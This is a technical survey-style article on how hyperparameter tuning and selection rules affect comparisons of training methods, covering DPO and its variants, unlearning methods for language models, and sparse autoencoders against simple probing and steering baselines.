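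Simple GRPO can be a strong baseline on this measure. Jayadas and colleagues cite JustRL, which used one fixed set of hyperparameters for two 1.5-billion-parameter models. It matched or beat more elaborate training pipelines with a fraction of their compute, and some standard additions to GRPO worsened its results.

Even a fair plot of score against compute is useful only if the benchmark can separate the methods. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that training on a benchmark's training questions gave nearly the same score as training on its test questions. On such a benchmark, a better training method has almost no room to show an advantage.

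## Direct preference optimization and its variants

Many qualities people want from a language model, such as a helpful tone, can't be checked against a reference answer. Developers train for them with *preference tuning*, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer judged better by a person or another model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) for this purpose in 2023, and many variants have since reportedly beaten it. When researchers tuned several of these variants on equal terms, most of the reported advantages over DPO disappeared.

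### From pairs of answers to a loss

Let y_w be the better answer to prompt x and y_l the worse one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a reward r and that

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent.

The older approach has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict these preferences. They then use PPO to train the language model to maximize the average of

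r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term penalizes drift from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

DPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the objective above has an exact solution:

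π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

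Δ measures how far training has moved the model toward the better answer. It starts at zero, so every pair initially has the same weight in the update, 1 − σ(βΔ) = 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, so that Δ = log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 1, the pair's weight falls to 0.2. With β = 0.1, it falls only to 0.47, and the ratio of the two probabilities would have to grow about a millionfold for it to reach 0.2. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from the reference.

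Most variants change this formula in one or two places. IPO replaces the loss with (Δ − 1/(2β))², which gives Δ a fixed target. SimPO drops the reference model, divides each answer's log-probability by its length |y| in tokens, and asks the better answer to win by a margin γ:

L = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

ORPO also drops the reference model and compares the two answers by their odds, p/(1 − p). Its original version had no β and combined preference tuning with supervised fine-tuning in a single stage.

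### DPO against PPO in 2024

By early 2024 DPO did well on academic benchmarks, although well-known products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether better training could improve PPO on those benchmarks. They started from a basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn. The table shows the percentage of APPS programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

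| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| PPO with normalized advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| The same with larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| The same with a slowly updated reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO builds its pairs from the model's own programs, which the dataset's tests mark right or wrong. It beat basic PPO at all three levels, but the first change to PPO reversed that order. On a dialogue dataset, even basic PPO did better than DPO, scoring 0.706 on a separate reward model, against 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.611 for ordinary DPO.

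Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO has its own weakness. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and the data contain only that pair. If a and b are the new probabilities of the better and worse answers, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss reaches its minimum whenever b is zero, even if a is only 0.1 and the other 0.9 goes to an unrated third answer. PPO's penalty applies to every answer the model writes, so it would discourage this drift.

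The experiments are consistent with this argument but do not prove it. On CodeContest, a harder programming dataset, a model that had solved 15.2 percent of the problems solved none after DPO and 22.4 percent after PPO. DPO's failure could come from its loss or from unsuitable settings. The paper's main experiments on improving DPO changed its data and starting model. An equally detailed test of β and the learning rate would be needed to distinguish between the two explanations.

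### Eight methods under one protocol

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with seven alternatives in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They applied the same supervised fine-tuning before every method and added a β parameter to the two that lacked one, ORPO and ASFT. Four of the methods are *pairwise*, meaning their loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are *pointwise*, meaning they raise the better answer's score and lower the worse one's separately.

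The table shows the search on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For most methods, it covered four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The last column is the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which a language model judges the answers.

| Method | Type | Range of β | Configurations | Best learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 0.001–0.1 | 18 | 10 | 19.0 |
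| IPO | Pairwise | 0.0007–0.1 | 18 | 10 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 0.05–5 | 7 | 6 (only one tried) | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 0.05–2 | 24 | 5 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 0.001–0.2 | 28 | 3 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 0.0001–0.05 | 36 | 3 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 0.00005–0.003 | 24 | 3 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 0.05–2 | 24 | 7 | 13.5 |

The ranges differ because β is on different scales in different methods. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, while SimPO averages them over its tokens. For a 300-token answer, a β of 1 in SimPO corresponds to about 0.0033 in DPO. The best values in this search were 1.0 for SimPO and 0.003 for DPO.

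The results do not clearly separate the four pairwise methods, whose confidence intervals of roughly 2 points either way overlap, but every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. If the grouping were irrelevant, the pairwise methods would take the top four places with probability 1/70, or about 0.014, because there are 70 ways to choose four methods from eight. The same separation appeared on Mistral 7B but not clearly on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. On an easier summarization task with 500 examples, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2 and 92.6 percent, each with a standard error of about 1.3 points.

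The pointwise methods got at least as many configurations as the pairwise ones, so unequal budgets do not explain the pairwise lead. SimPO's seven configurations understate its tuning, though, because its inventors had already found a suitable margin for this model size and dataset. The range of learning rates is a more serious concern, because three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest rate tried, and a still lower one might have narrowed the gap. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate and might also have gained from a wider search.

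The protocol did change the ranking in some cases. In a separate experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model, one-stage ORPO had a win rate of 14.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark judged by a language model, against 23.4 percent for DPO. Moving the supervised fine-tuning into its own stage raised ORPO to 24.1 percent. On the summarization task, tuning the newly added β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, far more than the 5.4-point gap between the best and worst methods after tuning. As with Adam's epsilon earlier, it is an open question whether ORPO and ASFT are still the same methods after these changes.

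### The DPO hyperparameter landscape

DPO's results vary enough with its settings to change the outcome of such comparisons. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 259,000 preference pairs. They trained every size with the same nine configurations, which combined learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and added others for a total of 10 to 18 per size. They scored each model on four chat benchmarks judged by language models and on seven static benchmarks, which test abilities such as mathematics and common sense against fixed answers.

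At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win 84.5 percent of direct comparisons with the worst. That gap is larger than DPO's 176-point gain over the starting model, and the worst configurations fell below that model.

Validation loss, the DPO loss on 1,300 pairs kept out of training, predicted these differences poorly. Across all model sizes, its rank correlation with performance was 0.18 for the chat benchmarks and 0.10 for the static ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Mahadik and colleagues also measured how far the configuration with the lowest loss fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 for the best configuration in the grid to 1 for the worst. The average shortfall was 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on static ones. For the smallest model, the configuration with the lowest loss performed worst on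 chat.

Part of the problem is that β appears in the loss. If two identical models both have Δ = 20 on some pair, the loss is 0.60 with β = 0.01 and 0.37 with β = 0.04, although both would write the same answers. But even comparing learning rates only within a fixed β, the loss's correlation with overall performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across sizes. Another reason is probably that the loss measures how a model rates answers somebody else wrote, whereas a chat benchmark scores the answers the model writes.

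The weak correlation may not hold for every training recipe. In earlier searches that used a different form of supervised fine-tuning and wider ranges, validation loss predicted scores on the static benchmarks fairly well (average correlation 0.67), but again did not predict scores on the chat benchmarks (0.16).

The choice of selection score can therefore decide a comparison between methods. Suppose a new method and DPO are equally good at their best, but a researcher picks the new method's settings by chat score and DPO's by validation loss. DPO would then fall short of its best result by more than half the gap between its best and worst configurations. If that held for Elo at 4 billion parameters, DPO would lose most of its gain over the starting model, and the new method would seem much better. Using validation loss for both would not make the comparison fair, because the loss could predict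 chat score well for one method and poorly for the other.

The best settings depend on the benchmark. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the chat benchmarks and 4 × 10⁻⁶ on the static ones. Rankings of configurations were fairly consistent across the chat benchmarks, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84, but hardly consistent at all across the static ones. An average over the chat benchmarks is therefore a more stable score for selecting settings, but a method tuned on it may score lower on mathematics than it could.

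Copying settings from another experiment is also risky. Among the nine shared configurations, the one that did best overall at 1.7 billion parameters was almost the worst at 4 billion. At 8 and 14 billion, the best configuration for the main dataset was the worst for UltraFeedback, another common set of preference pairs. A paper that runs DPO with published settings from a different model or dataset may therefore be comparing its method with DPO in one of its worst configurations.

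Each configuration had only one training seed, so some of these reversals could be noise. The grid was also narrow. The lowest β, 0.01, had the best combined score at every size on the main dataset, and Gorbatovski and colleagues had found that 0.003 worked best for their 8-billion-parameter model.

### Separate grids for DPO and SimPO

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) mainly propose running DPO a second time with an already tuned model as the reference. They also compared ordinary DPO with SimPO, using a separate search grid for each. With the learning rate fixed, they tried seven values of β between 0.005 and 1 for DPO, and twelve combinations for SimPO, with β at 2 or 2.5 and six margins from 0.3 to 1.6. They then tried four more learning rates with each method's two best settings, for a total of 15 configurations for DPO and 20 for SimPO. They do not say which score they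 used to choose among them.

Pan and colleagues found that whether SimPO or DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 depended on the starting model. SimPO led by 34.7 to 24.8 when they started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model after supervised fine-tuning, but DPO led by 52.2 to 51.7 when they started from the developer's own instruction-tuned version. A 3-billion-parameter Llama showed the same pattern. They suggest that the data explain the difference, because the responses in each pair they generated for the instruction-tuned models differed less in length, so SimPO's length correction had less effect.

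The grids could also explain the lead. For both base models, DPO did best with β = 0.005, the lowest value in its grid, so a smaller value might have raised its score further. SimPO always did best with the higher of its two β values, although Gorbatovski and colleagues, who searched a wider range, found an optimum of 1.0. Because both methods did best at the edge of their grids, the size of the lead is uncertain.

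Answer length also affects the ranking because judge models tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports both a raw win rate and one adjusted for length. The scores above are adjusted. On the instruction-tuned Llama, DPO's answers were 13 percent longer than SimPO's, and DPO led by 7.0 points on the raw score but 2.5 after the adjustment. In the one-stage and two-stage experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the adjustment changed the winner. Two-stage ORPO led DPO by 24.1 to 23.4 on the adjusted score, while DPO led by 20.0 to 17.8 on the raw one. Both gaps are small relative to the noise, but a paper that reported only one score could have named either method the winner.

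### The case for a method that needs less tuning

All of these comparisons rank methods by the best configuration found, which few users will find. If good settings change with the model and the dataset, users have to search again for each new project, and each trial requires a full training run followed by expensive evaluation. A method with a slightly lower best score but a wide range of good settings could then be the better choice, like method A in the opening example.

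SimPO's results can depend heavily on the margin γ. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with SimPO on pairs whose answers differed little in reward. With β fixed at 2, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2 to 49.5 percent. On pairs with large reward differences, they set β to 10, and the same change in γ had little effect. Part of this contrast comes from β, because SimPO's target gap in average log-probability is γ/β. A margin of 6 therefore sets a target gap of 3 when β is 2, but only 0.6 when β is 10.

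Their method replaces both settings with one number, ξ. If a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the two answers, training pushes the ratio

(a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

toward ξ. Multiplying both averages by β would leave this ratio unchanged, so β drops out, and the ratio always lies between −1 and 1. A user computes it for every pair with the starting model and sets ξ near the top of the resulting distribution. Fan and colleagues recommend the 90th to 95th percentile for pairs with small differences and the 97th to 99.9th for pairs with large ones.

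*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, by Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), makes a similar case. In tests on Mistral 7B, most values of β gave DPO poor scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, some below the starting model's, even though validation results were similar. The proposed remedy, RMiPO, adjusts SimPO's margin for each pair during training. But the user still has to set β and the minimum and maximum margins, one more number than SimPO needs. RMiPO saves tuning only if those three numbers work unchanged on new models and data.

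Both papers also report higher scores than existing methods, so neither tests the argument on a method that shortens the search without raising the best achievable score. The right test would measure the expected best score after one, two, five and twenty trials, on datasets that the inventors did not use to develop their recommendations. A shorter search is also less of an advantage when tuning takes less compute. Mahadik and colleagues found that the overall ranking of configurations after about 30 percent of a training run had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. A DPO user can therefore abandon most bad configurations early, so a variant that needs no search saves less compute.

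## Unlearning methods for language models

*Unlearning* means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. A developer may want a model to forget someone's private details, a copyrighted book or facts that would help build a weapon, and retraining a large model without that material is usually too expensive. Methods start from a *forget set*, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, which contains examples of what it should keep. Every method is therefore scored on both forgetting and retention. These goals conflict, and the choice of configuration affects both.

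### How the methods work

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so the method has no built-in stopping point. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows this by writing the gradient for a token with probability p as ∇p / p. The factor 1/p grows as p falls, so tokens the model has already forgotten get more and more weight, and the damage spreads to unrelated knowledge.

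*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, give its loss as

L = −γ L_forget + α L_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the average losses on the two sets, and γ and α set their weights.

*KL minimization* keeps the ascent term but replaces L_retain with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set have moved from the original model's. It only tries to keep the model's answers on the retain set as they were, whereas gradient difference can improve them.

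*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the signals inside the network. Let h(x) be the signals at one chosen layer for text x, h₀(x) the original model's signals, u a fixed random vector and c a scale. RMU minimizes

‖h(x) − c·u‖² on the forget set plus ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on the retain set

Text from the forget set then produces nearly the same meaningless signal whatever it is about, and later layers have little to work with.

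### A reversal between two learning rates

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu et al., 2026) tested nine unlearning methods on multimodal models, which take both images and text. The models had to forget some of 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and remember the rest. The score was average accuracy on the items to remember minus average accuracy on the items to forget, measured with pictures and wordings that the methods had not trained on.

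On LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU clearly beat KL minimization when both used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where KL minimization seemed to have no effect. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, KL minimization won by a wide margin. A benchmark that fixed one learning rate for every method could have produced either result.

KL minimization probably needs a high learning rate because it adds a KL penalty to gradient ascent. On a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, plain gradient ascent halved the average retain score at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, while KL minimization hardly changed the model at ten times that rate.

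Benchmarks in this field often use the same configuration for every method. Of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed, five did this, two tuned each method separately, and one did not list its settings.

### After a separate search for each method

Chew and colleagues then tried four learning rates for each method except MANU, which removes neurons instead of retraining them. They also tried a few values of any method-specific settings. Gradient difference, one of the oldest methods, ranked first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL. MANU, which had beaten gradient difference on an earlier benchmark, ranked sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen3-VL. KL minimization ranked third on LLaVA, ahead of RMU in fifth, but seventh on Qwen3-VL, behind RMU in fourth.

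The search may have left KL minimization under-tuned on Qwen3-VL, the problem it was meant to solve. It chose the highest learning rate tried for that method, 2 × 10⁻⁵, while RMU's range extended to 5 × 10⁻⁵, the rate at which KL minimization had worked on LLaVA. In 11 of the 16 learning-rate searches, the best value was the highest one tried, so several methods might have improved with a wider range. All runs also used a single seed.

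The table shows the scores after tuning, calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | LLaVA, all questions | LLaVA, with image | LLaVA, text only | Qwen3-VL, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 60.9 | 42.4 | 79.4 | 53.6 |
| KL minimization | 34.0 | 15.6 | 52.4 | 0.6 |
| RMU | 17.9 | 37.2 | −1.4 | 31.3 |

Even on LLaVA, whether KL minimization or RMU ranks higher depends on which questions are used to compare them. After RMU, the model could no longer answer questions about a landmark shown in a picture, but it could still answer them when the text named the landmark. RMU had cut the link between the picture and the facts without removing the facts. A developer who only wants to prevent recognition from photographs would prefer RMU, while one who wants the facts removed would prefer KL minimization.

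Gradient difference also benefits from how the score treats retained knowledge. Its average on LLaVA's retain questions was 62.6, above the original model's 56.8, because it trains on the retain set. About 6 points of its lead over KL minimization therefore come from learning rather than forgetting. The average rose even though accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained pictures fell from 72.3 to 48.5 percent.

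### Why two goals make selection harder

Unlearning methods are judged on both how much they forget and how much ability they retain, so two configurations cannot always be ranked as they could be with a single score. One may forget more while the other retains more. A higher learning rate typically increases forgetting and reduces retention. Choosing between such configurations requires deciding how much retained ability a given amount of forgetting is worth, and that decision affects both the configuration chosen for each method and the final ranking.

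Training loss is little help in deciding when to stop unlearning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *UnlearningSoup* that it moved steadily in one direction during unlearning, while the trade-off on test data first improved and then worsened. Validation loss in DPO is a similarly poor guide to chat performance, but in unlearning, running too long can also destroy the model.

### Over-unlearning in OpenUnlearning

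Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. They trained a small Llama model on all 200 authors, then used each method to make it forget a tenth of them. Because the authors are invented, the researchers could also train a model on only the other 180 to show what perfect unlearning would look like.

They gave each method a nominal 27 tuning trials, although the grid they list for gradient difference has only 20 configurations. They computed three scores between 0 and 1. The forgetting score is high when the model cannot reproduce the answers it was meant to forget. The utility score measures its other knowledge and its fluency. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles the retrained one under attacks that try to detect whether a text was in the training data.

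Two methods in the table, NPO and SimNPO, are related to DPO. NPO keeps only the part of DPO's loss that makes a bad answer less likely, and SimNPO also drops the reference model. The combined scores are harmonic means, which are low if any component is low.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined, all three | Combined, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
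| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

With all three scores, SimNPO ranked first and gradient difference last. Without the privacy score, gradient difference ranked first and SimNPO sixth. The retrained model was never trained on the forgotten authors, yet its forgetting score is only 0.31, because a model can predict parts of an answer from ordinary language. Gradient difference made the true answers far less likely than they would be for a model that had never been trained on them. This *over-unlearning* explains the reversal, because it raises the forgetting score but leaves a trace that an attacker can detect.

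The retrained model scores about 0.47 under the formula without privacy, lower than six of the eight methods. (The paper's table repeats 0.58, the value with privacy.) When the aim is to make the model behave as if it had never seen the data, the retrained model is the ideal result, so a ranking that puts it seventh measures the wrong thing. But someone removing dangerous knowledge may not mind over-unlearning.

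The ranking is also somewhat unfair to gradient difference, which came last. Dorna and colleagues chose every configuration by forgetting and utility alone, because a real developer would have no retrained model to measure privacy against. That rule favors configurations that over-unlearn. A gentler configuration of gradient difference might have done better across all three scores, but the search did not take privacy into account.

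They also measured forgetting on the forget set itself during tuning, which would normally count as tuning on the test set. They argue that this is acceptable because the developer knows exactly what the model has to forget and can keep checking that material until the model has forgotten it. In ordinary training, by contrast, the goal is to do well on unseen examples.

The argument is sound for a password or a particular passage but weaker for a concept such as a person's face, which can appear in any number of new photographs. Chew and colleagues found that models often seemed to forget more on the training pictures than on new pictures of the same things, so they tuned on five training images per concept and tested on ten others. As in domain generalization, the selection rule is part of the method. The right rule here depends on whether the target is a fixed text or a concept.

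### Combining both goals in one score

The most convenient remedy is to combine forgetting and retention into one number, which allows automatic tuning and can rank any set of methods. Chew and colleagues use the difference between the two, and Dorna and colleagues use their harmonic mean. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) also reports its method's gains as a single "Unlearning Quality" score.

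Which method ranks higher can depend on the formula used to combine forgetting and retention scores. Suppose method A scores 0.90 for forgetting and 0.50 for retention, while method B scores 0.65 and 0.70. A has the higher arithmetic mean (0.70 versus 0.675), but B has the higher harmonic mean (0.67 versus 0.64) because its scores are more balanced.

Some formulas give high scores even to models that haven't unlearned anything. Yang and colleagues combine the two goals with a root mean square, the square root of the average of the squared scores, so one high score can dominate the result. On their scale, where 10 is perfect, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 5.57 before any unlearning, and gradient difference scored 5.64 after seven rounds of tuning.

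### Matching retained ability first

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, avoid weighing the goals against each other. They bring every model back to about the same retained ability and then compare only forgetting. To do this, they mix the weights from before and after unlearning:

θ_mix = (1 − a) θ_before + a θ_after

At a = 1 this is the unlearned model, and at a = 0 it is the original. Lowering a restores retained ability but gives up some forgetting, so they look for a value that protects retained ability while giving up as little forgetting as possible. In one example, gradient ascent had forgotten more than NPO but retained less. After matching, NPO was better. They also found that, with good tuning, older methods, including variants of gradient ascent, could outperform many newer ones.

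The result can depend on the level of retained ability at which the models are matched. *GRU* (2025) therefore compares methods at 85, 90 and 95 percent of the original ability, and reports that its own method kept its advantage at all three levels.

Another weakness is that mixing changes the methods being compared. Yang and colleagues used a related procedure to improve unlearned models, mixing the original model with two unlearned ones. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, this raised the scores of gradient difference from 5.64 to 7.78 and of NPO from 6.19 to 7.29, which reversed their order. Mixing can evidently give more help to a method that over-unlearns than to one that does not. Comparing mixed models is fair for a user who plans to mix, but it may not predict which method works better without mixing.

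Dorna and colleagues also object to the measure of forgetting. Wang, Han and colleagues rely on *extraction strength*, the share of an answer that the model can complete after seeing the beginning. If it needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the extraction strength is 0.75. In their own tests, Dorna and colleagues found this the most reliable of twelve measures, but it detects neither over-unlearning nor a loss of fluency on the forgotten topics.

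### Reporting the whole frontier

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) plots every configuration of each method by forgetting and utility, rather than picking one configuration per method. It then keeps those that no other configuration of the same method beats on both, which form the method's *Pareto frontier*. Readers can compare how much each method forgets at the level of utility they need, such as 95 percent of the original.

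They summarize each frontier by the area under it. They rescale forgetting so that the original model is at 0 and the target is at 1, where the target is a retrained model or random guessing. Utility is a fraction of the original model's, and both scales stop at 1. Suppose a method's best configurations reach 0.4 forgetting with full utility, 0.8 with 0.9 utility, and 1 with 0.6. The area is

0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88

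The upper limits prevent two distortions seen earlier, because a method gains nothing by forgetting more than the target or by improving on the original model through training on the retain set. But the area still doesn't penalize over-unlearning, so it cannot replace a privacy test.

The paper's new method, PINT, trains the model so that its internal signals carry little information about the next token of the text to be forgotten. Its average area was 0.95, against at most 0.90 for six older methods. But the area is again a combined score, and it includes weak levels of forgetting that few users would accept. The frontier also depends on how forgetting is measured. On a set of BBC news articles, no method could reduce the model's question answering to the retrained model's level without losing at least a third of the model's utility. When forgetting was measured by whether the model still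 reproduced the articles word for word, PINT reached the retrained model's level and kept 91 percent of the utility.

A frontier also doesn't show how many configurations were tried to find it. Like a best score, it can only rise with more trials, and selection bias inflates it. All of these runs within a benchmark used the same seed.

Shkabrii and colleagues trained about 2,400 configurations, or about 43 for each method on each benchmark, using roughly 2,000 H100 GPU hours. On most benchmarks, they widened each method's search ranges until the results ran from almost no change to the target level of forgetting, and added values where the results changed sharply. This protects methods from the narrow ranges that may have hurt KL minimization on Qwen3-VL, but because they did not fix the number of trials, the tuning budgets were unequal.

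The exception is a test of whether a model still carries traces of random noise added to its training data, in which every method got nine runs. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91 percent of the original utility, and the best older method kept 63 percent. This is the paper's strongest evidence for PINT, because a difference in the number of runs cannot explain the large gap.

### What the tuning costs

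Few developers could run 43 configurations for each removal request. Yang and colleagues found that it took up to seven tuning runs to find a good configuration, and that the best settings transferred poorly. A new model or dataset could require about six more runs. Methods may therefore rank differently after seven runs than after 43.

The same number of runs can also require very different amounts of computation. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, seven rounds of tuning took 4.8 GPU-hours with gradient difference and 8.4 with NPO. When Shkabrii and colleagues made a model forget four Harry Potter books, one NPO run took two hours and one RMU run took 35 minutes, so a developer could try three RMU configurations in the time one NPO run takes.

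The mixing procedure of Yang and colleagues is partly meant to reduce the compute that tuning takes. It needs only two unlearning runs, which can be identical except for their random seed, and then tests six to eight mixtures, which is much faster than training. It was 2.4 to 3.3 times as fast as repeated tuning and usually gave better combined scores. But the gains were uneven across measures. After mixing, gradient difference had a higher combined score than NPO on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, yet a language model grading answer quality gave it 2.2 out of 10 and NPO 5.3.

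A frontier could account for tuning effort if researchers drew it for several budgets, such as one, seven and forty runs, or for equal GPU-hours for each method. They could get a rough estimate without new runs by averaging over random subsets of the configurations already trained, much like the expected best score for methods with a single goal. The result would still depend on the ranges the researchers chose.

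## Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Many interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to study what happens inside trained models. In early 2025, two large comparisons found that simpler tools usually worked better. Most of the disputes so far have been about baselines that got too little tuning, but here defenders of the newer method complained that the autoencoders had been used badly.

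### Features, probes and steering

As a language model reads a text, each layer represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called *activations*. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the list h as a much longer list z, in which almost all entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

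ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ sets weak entries to zero. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt list, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes large or numerous nonzero entries in z. Researchers hope that each entry of z, called a *feature*, will respond to one recognizable concept, such as baseball. Training uses no labels, so researchers usually have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most.

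Researchers can use a feature to detect a concept (*probing*) or to change the model's behavior (*steering*). Probing checks how active the feature is. Steering changes the activations h to h + αv while the model generates text, where v is the feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and α is the steering strength. Steering has no effect if α is too low and makes the text incoherent if α is too high.

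The simple baselines need examples of the concept or at least its name. *Difference of means* subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, which gives a vector w. To detect the concept in an activation h, one computes h·w, and to steer the model, one replaces h with h + αw. A *linear probe* is a logistic regression trained on the activations, and its weights can also serve as a steering vector. *Prompting* means asking a language model whether the concept is present, or instructing the model to include it.

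### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It drew 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of SAE features and used GPT-4o-mini to write example texts. The methods that need training got 144 examples per concept.

For steering, each model answered ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The team tried 14 strengths for each vector and concept, chose the strength that scored best on five of the instructions and measured it on the other five. Detection scores are the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA is a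 form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered more than five times as well as the SAEs, and difference of means beat them on both detection and steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, so the claim in the paper's title that even simple baselines outperform SAEs doesn't hold for every baseline on both tasks. The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

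The SAEs were at a disadvantage because each concept was a machine-written description of one SAE feature. If the description was wrong, the SAE steered toward something else, while the trained baselines learned from examples that matched the description. Using the same examples to choose a feature closed about 90 percent of the detection gap between the SAEs and difference of means. It did not improve steering, so detection scores are a poor way to choose features for steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' weak results partly reflect the quality of the descriptions.

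Some baselines may also have been under-tuned. To save computation, the team chose the linear probe's training settings by its detection score on ten concepts, even though the probe was also used for steering.

### Choosing features that steer

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that many features respond to the text a model reads but have little influence on what it writes. They proposed an *output score* to find the influential ones. To compute it, they took the tokens that a feature's direction should favor, amplified the feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how probable the best-ranked of those tokens became. The table shows their steering scores on Gemma-2-9B.

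| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, as reported in AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
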